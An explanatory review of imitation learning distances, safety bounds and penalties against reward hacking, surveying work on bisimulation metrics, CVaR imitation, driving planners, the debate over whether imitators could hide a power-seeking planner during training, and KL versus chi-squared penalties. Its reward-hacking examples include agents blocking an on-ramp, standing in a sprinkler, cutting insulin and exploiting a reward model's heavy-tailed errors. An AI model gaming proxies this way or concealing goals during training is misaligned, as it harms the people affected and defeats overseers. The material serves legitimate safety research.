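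The imitation experiment uses a tiny environment, a chain of five states with four actions (left, right, stay, and jump to the start). Moves sometimes go wrong. The demonstrator either always moves right or does so with occasional random actions. Calo and colleagues compared D-BOT with PW-DICE, which matches how often the agent visits each state, and with IOSTOM, which matches successive pairs of states. D-BOT steadily reduced both its distance to the demonstrator and the KL divergence between their policies. It did better than the other two methods when the demonstrator sometimes acted randomly.

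The researchers credit D-BOT's advantage to its time-respecting structure, which they say other methods lose by averaging. That is a plausible explanation for the advantage over PW-DICE but a poor one for the advantage over IOSTOM, because D-BOT's linear program uses only the demonstrator's starting state and how often it makes each move. If each process depends only on its current state, those frequencies determine it completely, so both methods define an exact match the same way and differ only in how they grade inexact ones. D-BOT's agent also learns through practice, while both baselines learn from fixed recordings.

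D-BOT would therefore miss the same difference that successive pairs miss. It would assign zero distance between the technician and the washing machine that rinses with probability 70%, since both stay on "vessel on the stand" equally often and leave it equally often. D-BOT doesn't compare the actual runs, and a comparison of them that respects time order would catch the difference.

The most obvious obstacle is the size of the program's table, which stores a number for every combination of two demonstrator states and two agent states. With five states each, the table holds 625 numbers, and with 300 it holds 8.1 billion. Calo and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred states, which rules out camera input and nearly every robot. Larger problems would need neural networks in place of the table, and the researchers expect these to be difficult to train stably.

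### Where would the reward come from?

The classical metric needs differences in reward, which imitation learning usually lacks. D-BOT's imitation experiment avoided this problem by using the 0/1 ground cost from the ring. Another D-BOT experiment, which compressed a 25-state process into 5 states, used differences in reward, but the reward was known in that case.

Without a reward, the bisimulation metric loses much of its appeal. With the 0/1 cost, the agent that walks over the cliff and the one that walks inland are both in the wrong state at every moment, so they are equally far from the demonstrator. A Euclidean cost would again place the one that goes over the edge closer. Matching by time doesn't correct a ground cost that ignores the hazard. The blocks are an easier case, because if the recordings continue after the stack is complete, the slow robot eventually reaches the same state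 as the person and stays there. Even with the 0/1 cost, its distance is then about 40% of the distance for a collapse.

An engineer who has a reward could train the agent to maximize it, but might match the demonstrator's rewards instead in case the reward is flawed. An agent that exploited a flaw to earn ten times as much reward as the demonstrator would then be far from the demonstrator, and training would move it back toward the demonstrator. This might be an advantage, but D-BOT's imitation experiment couldn't test it because the experiment had no reward.

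Even then, the metric can't detect differences in behavior that don't affect the rewards. If only state 0 of the ring gives a reward, both directions receive 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so their distance is zero. This is harmless on a ring, but it can be harmful for a walking robot that receives a reward of 1 per meter. A robot that steps into a cycle lane and causes a crash is at distance zero from one that stays on the pavement, provided it keeps walking at the same pace.

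### Learned versions and how they collapse

Images have too many possible states to tabulate, so researchers train an encoder to make the distance between two states' encodings match their distance under the metric. Such an encoder could in principle supply the ground cost for a Wasserstein distance between videos. People have mostly used these encoders to help ordinary reinforcement learning agents ignore distractions, such as a moving background.

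Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, found a weakness in the policy-specific version. No distance can exceed the largest difference in reward that the policy encounters, divided by $1-\gamma$:

$$\max_{s,t} d(s,t)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,t}|r(s)-r(t)|.$$

Early in training on a task with rare rewards, the agent may not have earned any reward yet. Every difference in reward is zero, so every distance is zero, and the encoder learns to map all states to the same point. The agent then can't tell states apart, which makes it unlikely to find the reward that would separate them. The original metric doesn't have this problem because it also includes the actions that would earn the reward.

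The distances can also grow without limit if the encoder learns from its own predictions of the next state and these are always a little too far apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong saw this on a pole-balancing task after they shrank the range of rewarded angles to 1% of its usual size. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the leading method at the time, performed poorly, while a standard algorithm with no metric solved the task.

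They added a cap on the size of the encoder's outputs, a bonus for visiting states the agent predicts badly, and a requirement that the encoding reveal which action the agent took. With these changes, the agent could balance the pole even when they mixed random numbers into its observations, a test the standard algorithm failed. They also warned that an encoder trained to discard distractions may discard something that matters in a situation it hasn't seen, which could be unsafe.

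Collapse is still an active problem. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the actual reward with random draws from a predicted reward distribution, so the expected difference between two states is never zero. They report better exploration in simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks. But where the agent has seen no reward, the guaranteed separation comes from noise in the draws, which keeps the encoder from collapsing without indicating which states matter.

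More broadly, it is unclear whether the metric itself improves performance in these systems. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods from this family on 34 simulated control tasks with various kinds of noise, 370 configurations in all. DBC consistently did worst. SimSR did best when the agent observed the robot's state directly, but it also trains its encoder to predict its own next output and rescales the encodings to a standard length. Adding a similar rescaling to DeepMDP, which makes such predictions but uses no metric, raised its average score on six tasks from 364 to 790 out of 1,000, compared with 776 for SimSR.

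Luo and colleagues also trained separate encoders on the metric alone. These filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their next output, and adding the metric to that prediction objective generally didn't help. In theory, only the original all-actions metric is guaranteed to filter noise perfectly, and it is too hard to approximate on tasks of this size. All five methods instead approximate the policy-specific metric or a related one, which can fail to filter perfectly even when the policy is optimal.

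None of these results come from imitation experiments, but they suggest that a learned bisimulation metric would be an unreliable ground cost, and that an encoder trained to predict what comes next might work just as well.

### Comparing two different environments

A demonstrator often works in a different environment from the agent's, for example in a simulator or with a human body. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the original metric to this case by taking the rewards and next states of $s$ from one environment and those of $s'$ from the other. They proved that the extended metric still behaves like a distance and bounds the difference in optimal value. A policy-specific version bounds the difference in value when the same policy runs in both environments.

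They also bounded the loss from moving a policy between environments. The loss here is the gap between the policy's value and the best achievable value, in whichever state that gap is largest. If $\bar d$ is the largest distance between a state in the new environment and its counterpart in the old one,

$$\text{loss in the new environment}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\bar d+\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\text{loss in the old one}).$$

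In tests on random environments with 20 states, the bound always held, while an earlier measure of similarity sometimes underestimated the loss. But the bound can be too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.9, the multipliers are 20 and 19. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound gives no information once $\bar d$ reaches 0.5.

The distance also takes a lot of data to estimate. Tao and colleagues give a sufficient sample size for any chosen accuracy. For 20 states, the same discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1, about 6 million samples of every action in every state are enough to get within 1 of the true distance with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure and fewer samples may do in practice, but it grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

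## Does a small distance guarantee safe behavior?

A small distance can limit how much less reward the agent gets than the demonstrator. The strength of that limit depends on which distance measure is small. Whether the limit is enough for safety depends on how rare disasters are and how heavily the reward penalizes them.

### Two bounds on lost reward

Suppose that some reward $r$, between 0 and 1 at every step, captures what people want from the task. Nobody has to know what it is. If $\rho_D$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the agent, their average rewards per step satisfy

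$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_D}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r]\,\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(\rho_D,\rho_\pi).$$

The worst reward for the agent is 1 wherever the demonstrator spends more time than the agent and 0 elsewhere, which makes the gap equal to the total variation. *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation* (2020) uses this kind of equivalence to justify total variation as a training objective. A small KL divergence in either direction also limits the gap, though less tightly, because total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

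The Wasserstein distance gives a guarantee only if the reward is smooth. If $r$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of ground cost, then according to *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the discounted totals differ by at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,W(\rho_D,\rho_\pi).$$

This follows from the dual form. The function $r/L$ satisfies the slope constraint, so it is one of the allowed critics, and the two averages of any allowed critic differ by at most $W$.

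A cliff breaks the smoothness condition. Suppose a walker receives a reward of 1 per step on land and 0 over the edge. Two positions a millimeter apart, on opposite sides of the edge, differ in reward by 1, so $L$ must be at least 10 per centimeter, and the required value grows without limit as the positions get closer. Reward can change just as abruptly in traffic, where a centimeter can determine whether a car hits a cyclist.

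Adding 50 cm to the distance between positions on opposite sides of the edge fixes the bound. These positions are now at least 50 cm apart, so $L$ is 1/50. The walker that spends 1% of its steps on the line over the edge has a distance of 0.61 cm from the demonstrator, so the bound limits its loss to 0.0122 per step, compared with a true loss of 0.01. Total variation gives exactly 0.01 without the added distance, but its bound is too loose to be useful for the walker 50 cm inland. That walker loses no reward, but it shares no position with the demonstrator, so its total variation is 1 and the bound would allow it to lose all its reward.

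It can also take a lot of data to guarantee a small total variation. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed an agent that earns 1 for any state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 for any other. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, enough data will bring the agent within any chosen distance. By Ciosek's formula, guaranteeing a total variation of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 160 billion demonstrated steps when there are 20 states and the demonstrator's starting point stops mattering after about 10 steps. A distance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. These are worst-case figures, and the method did well on simulated robots with ordinary amounts of data.

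### One crash in a hundred runs

Suppose the demonstrator never crashes, and the agent copies it perfectly except that it crashes in 1 run out of 100. Each run has 1,000 steps. The distance depends on what the designer compares:

| What is compared | Crash's share | Total variation | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How each run turned out | 1% | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | ∞ |
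| States, with the crash lasting one step | 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000035 | ∞ |
| States, with the crash lasting until the run's time limit | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | ∞ |

In the second row, the crash happens in one run in 100 and lasts one step out of 1,000, so its share of the state occupancy is 0.00001. In the third row, the crash state lasts until the time limit, as if the wreck stayed on the road. If a crash is equally likely at any step, it then fills about half of its run on average, and its share is 500 times as large.

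The agent's crash rate can't exceed the demonstrator's by more than the total variation distance between their outcomes. Total variation between states gives a much weaker safety guarantee. In runs of 1,000 steps, an agent that crashed for one step in every run would be only 0.001 away from the demonstrator. To guarantee at most one crash in a million runs, the distance between states would have to be below one in a billion.

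A lasting crash state helps less when later steps are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything from step 500 onward carries 0.7% of the weight, so a crash then has a share of 0.00007 even if it lasts forever. The state also has to record that the run ended in a crash, and Discriminator-Actor-Critic's extra state does not record this.

The bounds also hold only if no step is worth more than 1. If a crash does as much harm as losing a million good steps, the bounds allow a million times as much loss, and a distance of 0.00001 no longer rules out serious harm. Reverse KL is infinite in all three rows, but as with the dropped vessel, we can't establish that from a finite set of demonstrations, and programmers usually cap the penalty.

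### Matching the worst runs

One response is to compare the worst runs separately. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common measure in finance, is the average result over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Suppose a normal run earns 100 and a crash earns 0. An agent that crashes once in 100 runs averages 99, just 1 less than a demonstrator that never crashes. Over the worst 1% of runs, the agent averages 0, 100 less than the demonstrator.

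Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that this can happen to any agent trained on an ordinary Wasserstein distance. Even when the occupancy measures are within $\delta$ of each other, the gap in CVaR can be at least $\delta/\alpha$. Their method extends GAIL by looking for the cost function $c$ that most exposes the agent on a combination of average and tail:

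$$\big(\mathbb{E}[C_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[C_D]\big)+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[C_\pi]-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[C_D]\big).$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of a run under $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the tail matters. In effect, the method gives extra weight to the agent's worst runs before comparing occupancy measures. One version compares them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the other uses the Wasserstein distance.

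They tested both on balancing a pole on a cart, after making some of the pushes come out at a random strength. With $\alpha=0.3$, the scores were:

| Method | Average over all runs | Average over the worst 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 333 | 294 |
| GAIL (Jensen–Shannon) | 296 | 109 |
| Risk-sensitive, Jensen–Shannon | 319 | 208 |
| GAIL with Wasserstein distance | 275 | 30 |
| Risk-sensitive, Wasserstein | 282 | 59 |

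The tail improved far more than the average did. On a simulated walker, the Jensen–Shannon version raised the average over the worst 30% from 5,341 to 6,111, compared with the demonstrator's 6,440. The Wasserstein versions did worse. Lacotte and colleagues attribute this to the method used to limit the critic's slope, which greatly restricts what a small network can represent.

These settings would do little about our rare crash. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.5$, as used for the pole, the extra weight raises the crash's share from 1% to at most 1.8%. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=1$, the share could rise to about 50%, but only one run in a hundred would provide information about the tail. Lacotte and colleagues already needed 100 demonstrations, several times as many as GAIL is usually given.

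*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) matches the whole distribution of returns (a return is a run's total reward) instead of one part of it. If two return distributions are within a Wasserstein distance of $\epsilon$, their averages differ by at most $\epsilon$ and their CVaRs by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$. In the crash example, $\epsilon$ is 1 and both limits are exact. This Wasserstein distance uses the difference in return as its ground distance, so the reward has no sudden drop. Matching in total variation would be stricter, but Lazzati and Metelli proved that it can take exponentially many demonstrations.

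A policy that depends only on the current state can't always match the demonstrator's return distribution, even in tasks of three steps. Lazzati and Metelli therefore let the policy also depend on the reward earned so far. They proved that copying how often the demonstrator takes each action, given the step, the state and the reward so far, reproduces the return distribution exactly. This would fix our washing machine if each rinse earned a reward of 1, because the reward so far would then be the number of rinses, and the machine would learn to rinse twice and release.

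The main algorithms require a known reward. A version for unknown rewards has to match returns under every possible reward, and it requires knowing how the environment responds to each action. Unlike a direct penalty for crashes, return matching copies how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

### Writing the target by hand

Demonstrations can't prove that a state is off limits, but an engineer can specify that it is. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) train an agent to match a hand-specified distribution over states. They suggest that in safety-critical work, specifying that the demonstrator never visits certain states may be easier than repeatedly adjusting a penalty.

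The method alternates between training a policy on the current reward and changing the reward to bring the policy's states closer to the target. It works with any f-divergence, but reverse KL suits this purpose well. Its penalty for entering a forbidden state is infinite, and here the engineer set that state's target probability to zero, so the zero doesn't come from a gap in the data. Reverse KL also lets the engineer use relative weights that don't sum to 1, because rescaling the target shifts every policy's divergence by the same constant.

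Nobody has shown yet that matching a hand-written target distribution keeps an agent safe. Ni and colleagues used targets made of one or two bell curves around places a robot arm should reach, with no forbidden region. The engineer also has to know the danger in advance, as with an explicit penalty.

### Small errors that grow

Comparing only actions in the demonstrator's states, as behavior cloning does, guarantees much less than matching occupancy measures.

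Total variation can't distinguish small errors from large ones when comparing deterministic policies with continuous actions. A steering angle that is off by a thousandth of a degree counts as a different action, so two policies that never agree exactly are at the maximum distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance between such close actions is tiny, but the bound then requires the agent's long-run value to change smoothly with its action. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) gives a simple example where this can fail even though the dynamics and reward are smooth. The state is a number between −1 and 1, each step multiplies it by 1.15 until it reaches a limit, and the reward is proportional to the state. With a discount factor of 0.75, the slope of the value at zero is 7.27 times the slope of the reward. With a discount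 factor of 0.9, it is infinite because differences between nearby states grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

Simchowitz and colleagues used this problem to prove the exponential lower bound mentioned at the start. In the tasks they built, the error during execution is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the error on the demonstrations, where $H$ is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

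The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's corrections keep its own environment stable but would destabilize the other, and the agent can't tell from the recordings which environment it is in. An agent that did nothing would be stable in both but would imitate the demonstrator badly. In a simulation of such a task, doing nothing or acting at random eventually beat every trained policy, because the errors from these two strategies were large at first but never grew.

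The result covers smooth policies that see only the current state and whose randomness doesn't depend on that state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices avoid this limitation. If the environment damps disturbances on its own, predicting long enough chunks of actions is sufficient, because the agent reacts to its own errors less often. If it doesn't, no method can succeed from clean recordings alone, but adding noise while the demonstrator acts produces examples of recovery without requiring the demonstrator to answer questions during training.

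### Displacement and collisions on the road

Driving research has tested the link between closeness and safety most directly. Researchers in that field usually measure closeness by displacement error, the average distance between where a planner would put the car and where the human driver put it at the same moment. This metric uses a Euclidean ground cost.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, compared three planners on 151 difficult scenes. People, helped by AI agents, judged whether each plan added a threat that the human driver's path didn't have:

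| Planner | Displacement error over 5 seconds | Added a collision threat | Added any threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 17% | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 16% | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 9% | 51% |

Of the three planners, the one whose behavior was closest to the human's was the most dangerous, and the one farthest from it was the safest. The sample is small, the differences in displacement are slight, and "any threat" includes driving that is merely poor. Within a single planner's output, larger displacements tended to be more dangerous. This link was weaker across planners because the same displacement can take a car toward an obstacle or along a safe alternative.

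Other studies also suggest that a small distance does not guarantee safe driving. *ReCogDrive* (2025) describes a planner that followed the human paths closely but still often collided or left the road. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) found that planners trained from different random starting points had almost the same imitation error but drove very differently once their own actions determined what came next. Earlier work had found no reliable link between displacement error and how well a planner does in a full simulation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) used published results for eight planners to examine which tests that need little compute do predict simulation performance. The product of three scores, for avoiding collisions, staying on drivable ground and making progress, ranked the planners in nearly the same order as the simulation (a rank correlation of 0.90).

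A recent training method deliberately gives up some closeness to demonstrated behavior for safety. In *Apollo World* (2026), Baidu trained simulated road users to behave like real ones. It first trained the agents by cloning, then had them practice from their own earlier mistakes. Neither stage penalized collisions directly, so Baidu added a final stage of reinforcement learning. The penalty was 10 points for a collision or for crossing a hard boundary, but at most 1 point per unit of deviation from the recorded path, so agents lost far fewer points for a small detour than for a collision.

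### Is resembling a person enough?

In a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that very capable AI systems that imitate people might be dangerous. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should learn something like a planner, though not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, and the model might learn a version without that limit. Such a planner could seek power as a means to its ends. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and noted that the errors might be harmless.

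Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to this and five similar arguments. They start from the premise that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation, which training strongly discourages. On Krueger's planner, they argue that a model has to fit all the data. People visibly don't plan like something that would take over the world to secure its goal, so a capable learner would detect the difference and correct it.

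Suppose a million recorded decisions include 100 in which a planner without the limit would choose differently from the person, and the planner gives the person's actual choice a probability of 1% each time. Each of those decisions adds 4.6 nats to the planner's prediction loss, for a total of 460. That is about 660 bits of evidence for the limit, probably far more than are needed to describe such a limit. An ideal learner would therefore learn the limit, as Cohen and Hutter say. But the average loss over all million decisions is only 0.00046 nats per decision, and a real training run could easily stop with an error that small remaining.

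If none of the million decisions separates the two planners, the data provide no evidence for choosing between them, and the simpler one may be preferred. Cohen and Hutter's best answer is that the planners are unlikely to match on every decision, because an unlimited planner would behave strangely in ordinary life long before it had a chance at total control. That seems right for a planner that acts on its goal whenever it can, but it is less convincing for one that differs from people only when offered great power, since hardly anyone in the recordings is in that position.

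They are right that a takeover itself would be a terrible imitation, but training measures how well the agent imitates on average. An imitator that departs from human behavior in one decision in a million is an excellent match by every measure in the crash table except reverse KL. If anything protects us, it is that a takeover needs many such departures in a row. If they were independent errors, ten in a row would have a probability of $10^{-60}$. But a planner with the wrong goal wouldn't make independent errors, because its first departure would make the next one likely.

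The disagreement is therefore about whether such a planner could persist through training. In the most worrying case, it imitates people during training and waits. Cohen and Hutter argue that this planner would do nothing except allow the rest of the network to imitate, so training should replace it with something simpler that always allows this. They concede that the argument is not conclusive and that it depends on how the network is built.

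Even if they are right, their conclusion is only about human extinction, so it doesn't rule out lesser harms, such as many car crashes. It also covers only models that learn by predicting what people do, and they explicitly exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. An agent trained on an imitation reward is a reinforcement learning agent, and as the looping examples showed, it can collect more of that reward by behaving unlike the demonstrator. Their conclusion also doesn't imply that an imitator can keep another agent safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that a KL penalty for straying from an imitator is not a reliable safeguard.

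## Does a penalty for leaving a trusted policy prevent reward hacking?

The agents in the earlier sections earned reward only for resembling a demonstrator. Engineers also use the same distances as a penalty on top of some other reward, to limit the damage when that reward is wrong. The agent maximizes

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_0),$$

where $J$ is the average discounted reward per step, $\tilde R$ is a proxy reward (an imperfect stand-in for what people want) and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The trusted policy $\pi_0$ takes the demonstrator's place. Chatbot developers commonly train this way. Their proxy is a reward model that predicts human ratings, and their trusted policy is the chatbot as it was before this stage of training.

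An exact copy of the trusted policy gets the best possible score when resemblance is the only reward, but usually not when the agent also earns a proxy reward. A policy that differs slightly from the trusted one can then score higher by raising the proxy reward more than it raises the distance penalty. Training searches for such a policy, whether or not it is harmful.

### Penalizing actions or penalizing occupancy

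The usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in the states the agent reaches. The alternative compares their occupancy measures. For KL, the two are related by

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_0(s,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_0(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the action penalty. It leaves out the first term on the right, which measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time spent in each state.

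Suppose the trusted controller of an insulin pump switches the pump off by mistake on 0.1% of steps, and the pump then stays off until the run ends. The proxy reward counts the money saved on insulin, so an agent learns to switch the pump off on 1% of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted share of time the pump is off rises from 9% to 50%. The action penalty is only 0.007 nats, while the KL divergence between occupancy measures is 0.56 nats.

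*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found the same pattern in a realistic simulator of diabetes patients. An agent that gave slightly less insulin than the trusted policy left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The paper also proved that no f-divergence between actions, averaged over steps, can guarantee that a higher penalized score means a better outcome. The proof holds the penalty's weight fixed and lets the runs be as long as necessary, so it doesn't cover a penalty on the total over a run. In the pump example, the discounted total is 0.71 nats. For KL, this total is never smaller than the occupancy divergence.

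For a chatbot that writes one answer, the total action penalty and the occupancy penalty are equal under KL, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They can differ once the model uses tools or holds a conversation, because the same actions can then lead to different states.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that people choose a proxy reward because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behavior. They require a correlation $r>0$ between the two rewards over the state-action pairs that the trusted policy visits. They define reward hacking as when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the trusted policy.

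This definition leads to a guarantee. Let $\Delta$ be the agent's gain over the trusted policy in true reward $R$ and $\tilde\Delta$ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the trusted policy. If the agent never does anything the trusted policy never does, then

$$\Delta\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_0)}\Big).$$

With a correlation of 0.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17, but a proxy gain of 0.7 doesn't guarantee any improvement. The proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2} = 1$, so the bound helps only if the agent achieves more than 80% of that limit. In some environments no policy can do that, even though a better policy than the trusted one exists. Maximizing the right-hand side of the bound is still safe in theory, because the agent can always score zero by copying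 the trusted policy.

They tested penalties in five environments where agents hack the proxy if nothing restrains them:

- **Traffic:** The proxy is average speed, and the true goal is short commutes. The agent parks on a highway on-ramp, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars behind it wait forever.
- **Pandemic:** The agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political cost.
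- **Glucose:** The agent doses insulin. The proxy emphasizes its price, and the true reward measures the patient's health.
- **Chatbot:** A small reward model is the proxy, and a model over 100 times larger stands in for the truth.
- **Tomatoes:** In a small grid world, the agent can stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best weight for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. Higher is better for all scores.

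| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action pairs, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
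| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, the action penalties did so by leaving the agent about where it started, while the occupancy penalties let it improve. On the glucose task, the best occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward, but on the pandemic task the best closed only 21%. Comparing occupancies of state-action pairs beat comparing actions in all four environments where the two differ. Comparing states alone did not help with traffic.

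The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared did clearly better on the tomato task and slightly better in most other comparisons, but KL between states did best on the pandemic task. With the chatbot, chi-squared was mainly more consistent. Its five runs won 52% to 54% of comparisons against the trusted policy, whereas one of the KL runs won only 12%.

These results use well-chosen weights, and choosing them required the true reward, which a real engineer doesn't have. In theory the weight follows from $r$, but computing $r$ also requires the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also used the true reward to choose the weight when it tested this kind of penalty as a baseline.

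### Why chi-squared punishes rare behavior more steeply

Let $w$ be the agent's probability of a state-action pair divided by the trusted policy's, the inverse of the density ratio used so far. Reverse KL is the agent's average of $\ln w$, and chi-squared is its average of $w-1$:

| $w$ | KL term | Chi-squared term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

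Suppose the trusted policy does something once in a million steps and the agent does it on 1% of steps. The KL divergence is 0.08, which a modest gain in proxy reward could outweigh. The chi-squared divergence is 100. (Laidlaw and colleagues penalize its square root, which is 10.)

In practice a discriminator has to estimate $w$, and its estimates are least accurate for behavior it has rarely seen. Laidlaw and colleagues capped the resulting penalty because it sometimes became extremely large. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that agents trained this way still visited states and actions that the trusted policy never visits, where the penalty should be infinite. They attributed this to too little discriminator training, and training the discriminator more greatly reduced these visits.

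Liu and colleagues also derived the exact worst case over all true rewards with the assumed correlation:

$$\Delta\;\ge\; r\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_0)-\tilde\Delta^2}.$$

In the earlier example, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.19 instead of 0.17. It becomes positive at the same proxy gain as the older bound, so it strengthens the guarantee but doesn't extend it to new cases. Agents trained on this objective had better worst-case scores than agents trained with the older penalty. However, those scores exclude runs that reached situations the trusted policy doesn't cover, where the worst case has no limit.

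### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail even when it is calculated exactly. The paper treats the proxy reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, an agent can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

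The trick is to take the answers whose score exceeds some very high $t$ and raise their combined probability to $c/t$, leaving everything else nearly alone. The average score rises by at least about $c$, since the agent collects more than $t$ on a fraction $c/t$ of answers. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P_0(\text{score}>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost vanishes as $t$ rises.

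For example, suppose the trusted policy's score is pure error, averages 1.5, and exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Set $c=10$. The last column gives the cost of the same trick when the probability is $e^{-t}$ instead, which is a light tail:

| $t$ | Share of answers above $t$ | Average score (heavy tail) | KL (heavy tail) | KL (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
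| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Raising $c$ to 1,000 in the last row would bring the average score to about 1,500 with a divergence of only 0.03 nats. The answers would be no more useful on average, because almost all of them would be the same as before and the rest would score well by mistake.

Kwa and colleagues point out that applying KL to occupancy measures doesn't help. Chi-squared does help here, because it is 100,000 in the second row and keeps growing with $t$. More generally, the proxy gain is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, so chi-squared limits the gain whenever that standard deviation is finite. If scores exceeded $t$ with probability $1/t^{1.5}$, the standard deviation would be infinite and chi-squared would also shrink to zero as $t$ grows.

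Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, give heavy-tailed rewards. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best result 1% of the time would move the agent 13.35 nats from the trusted policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out text that would give the agent more reward for the same distance.

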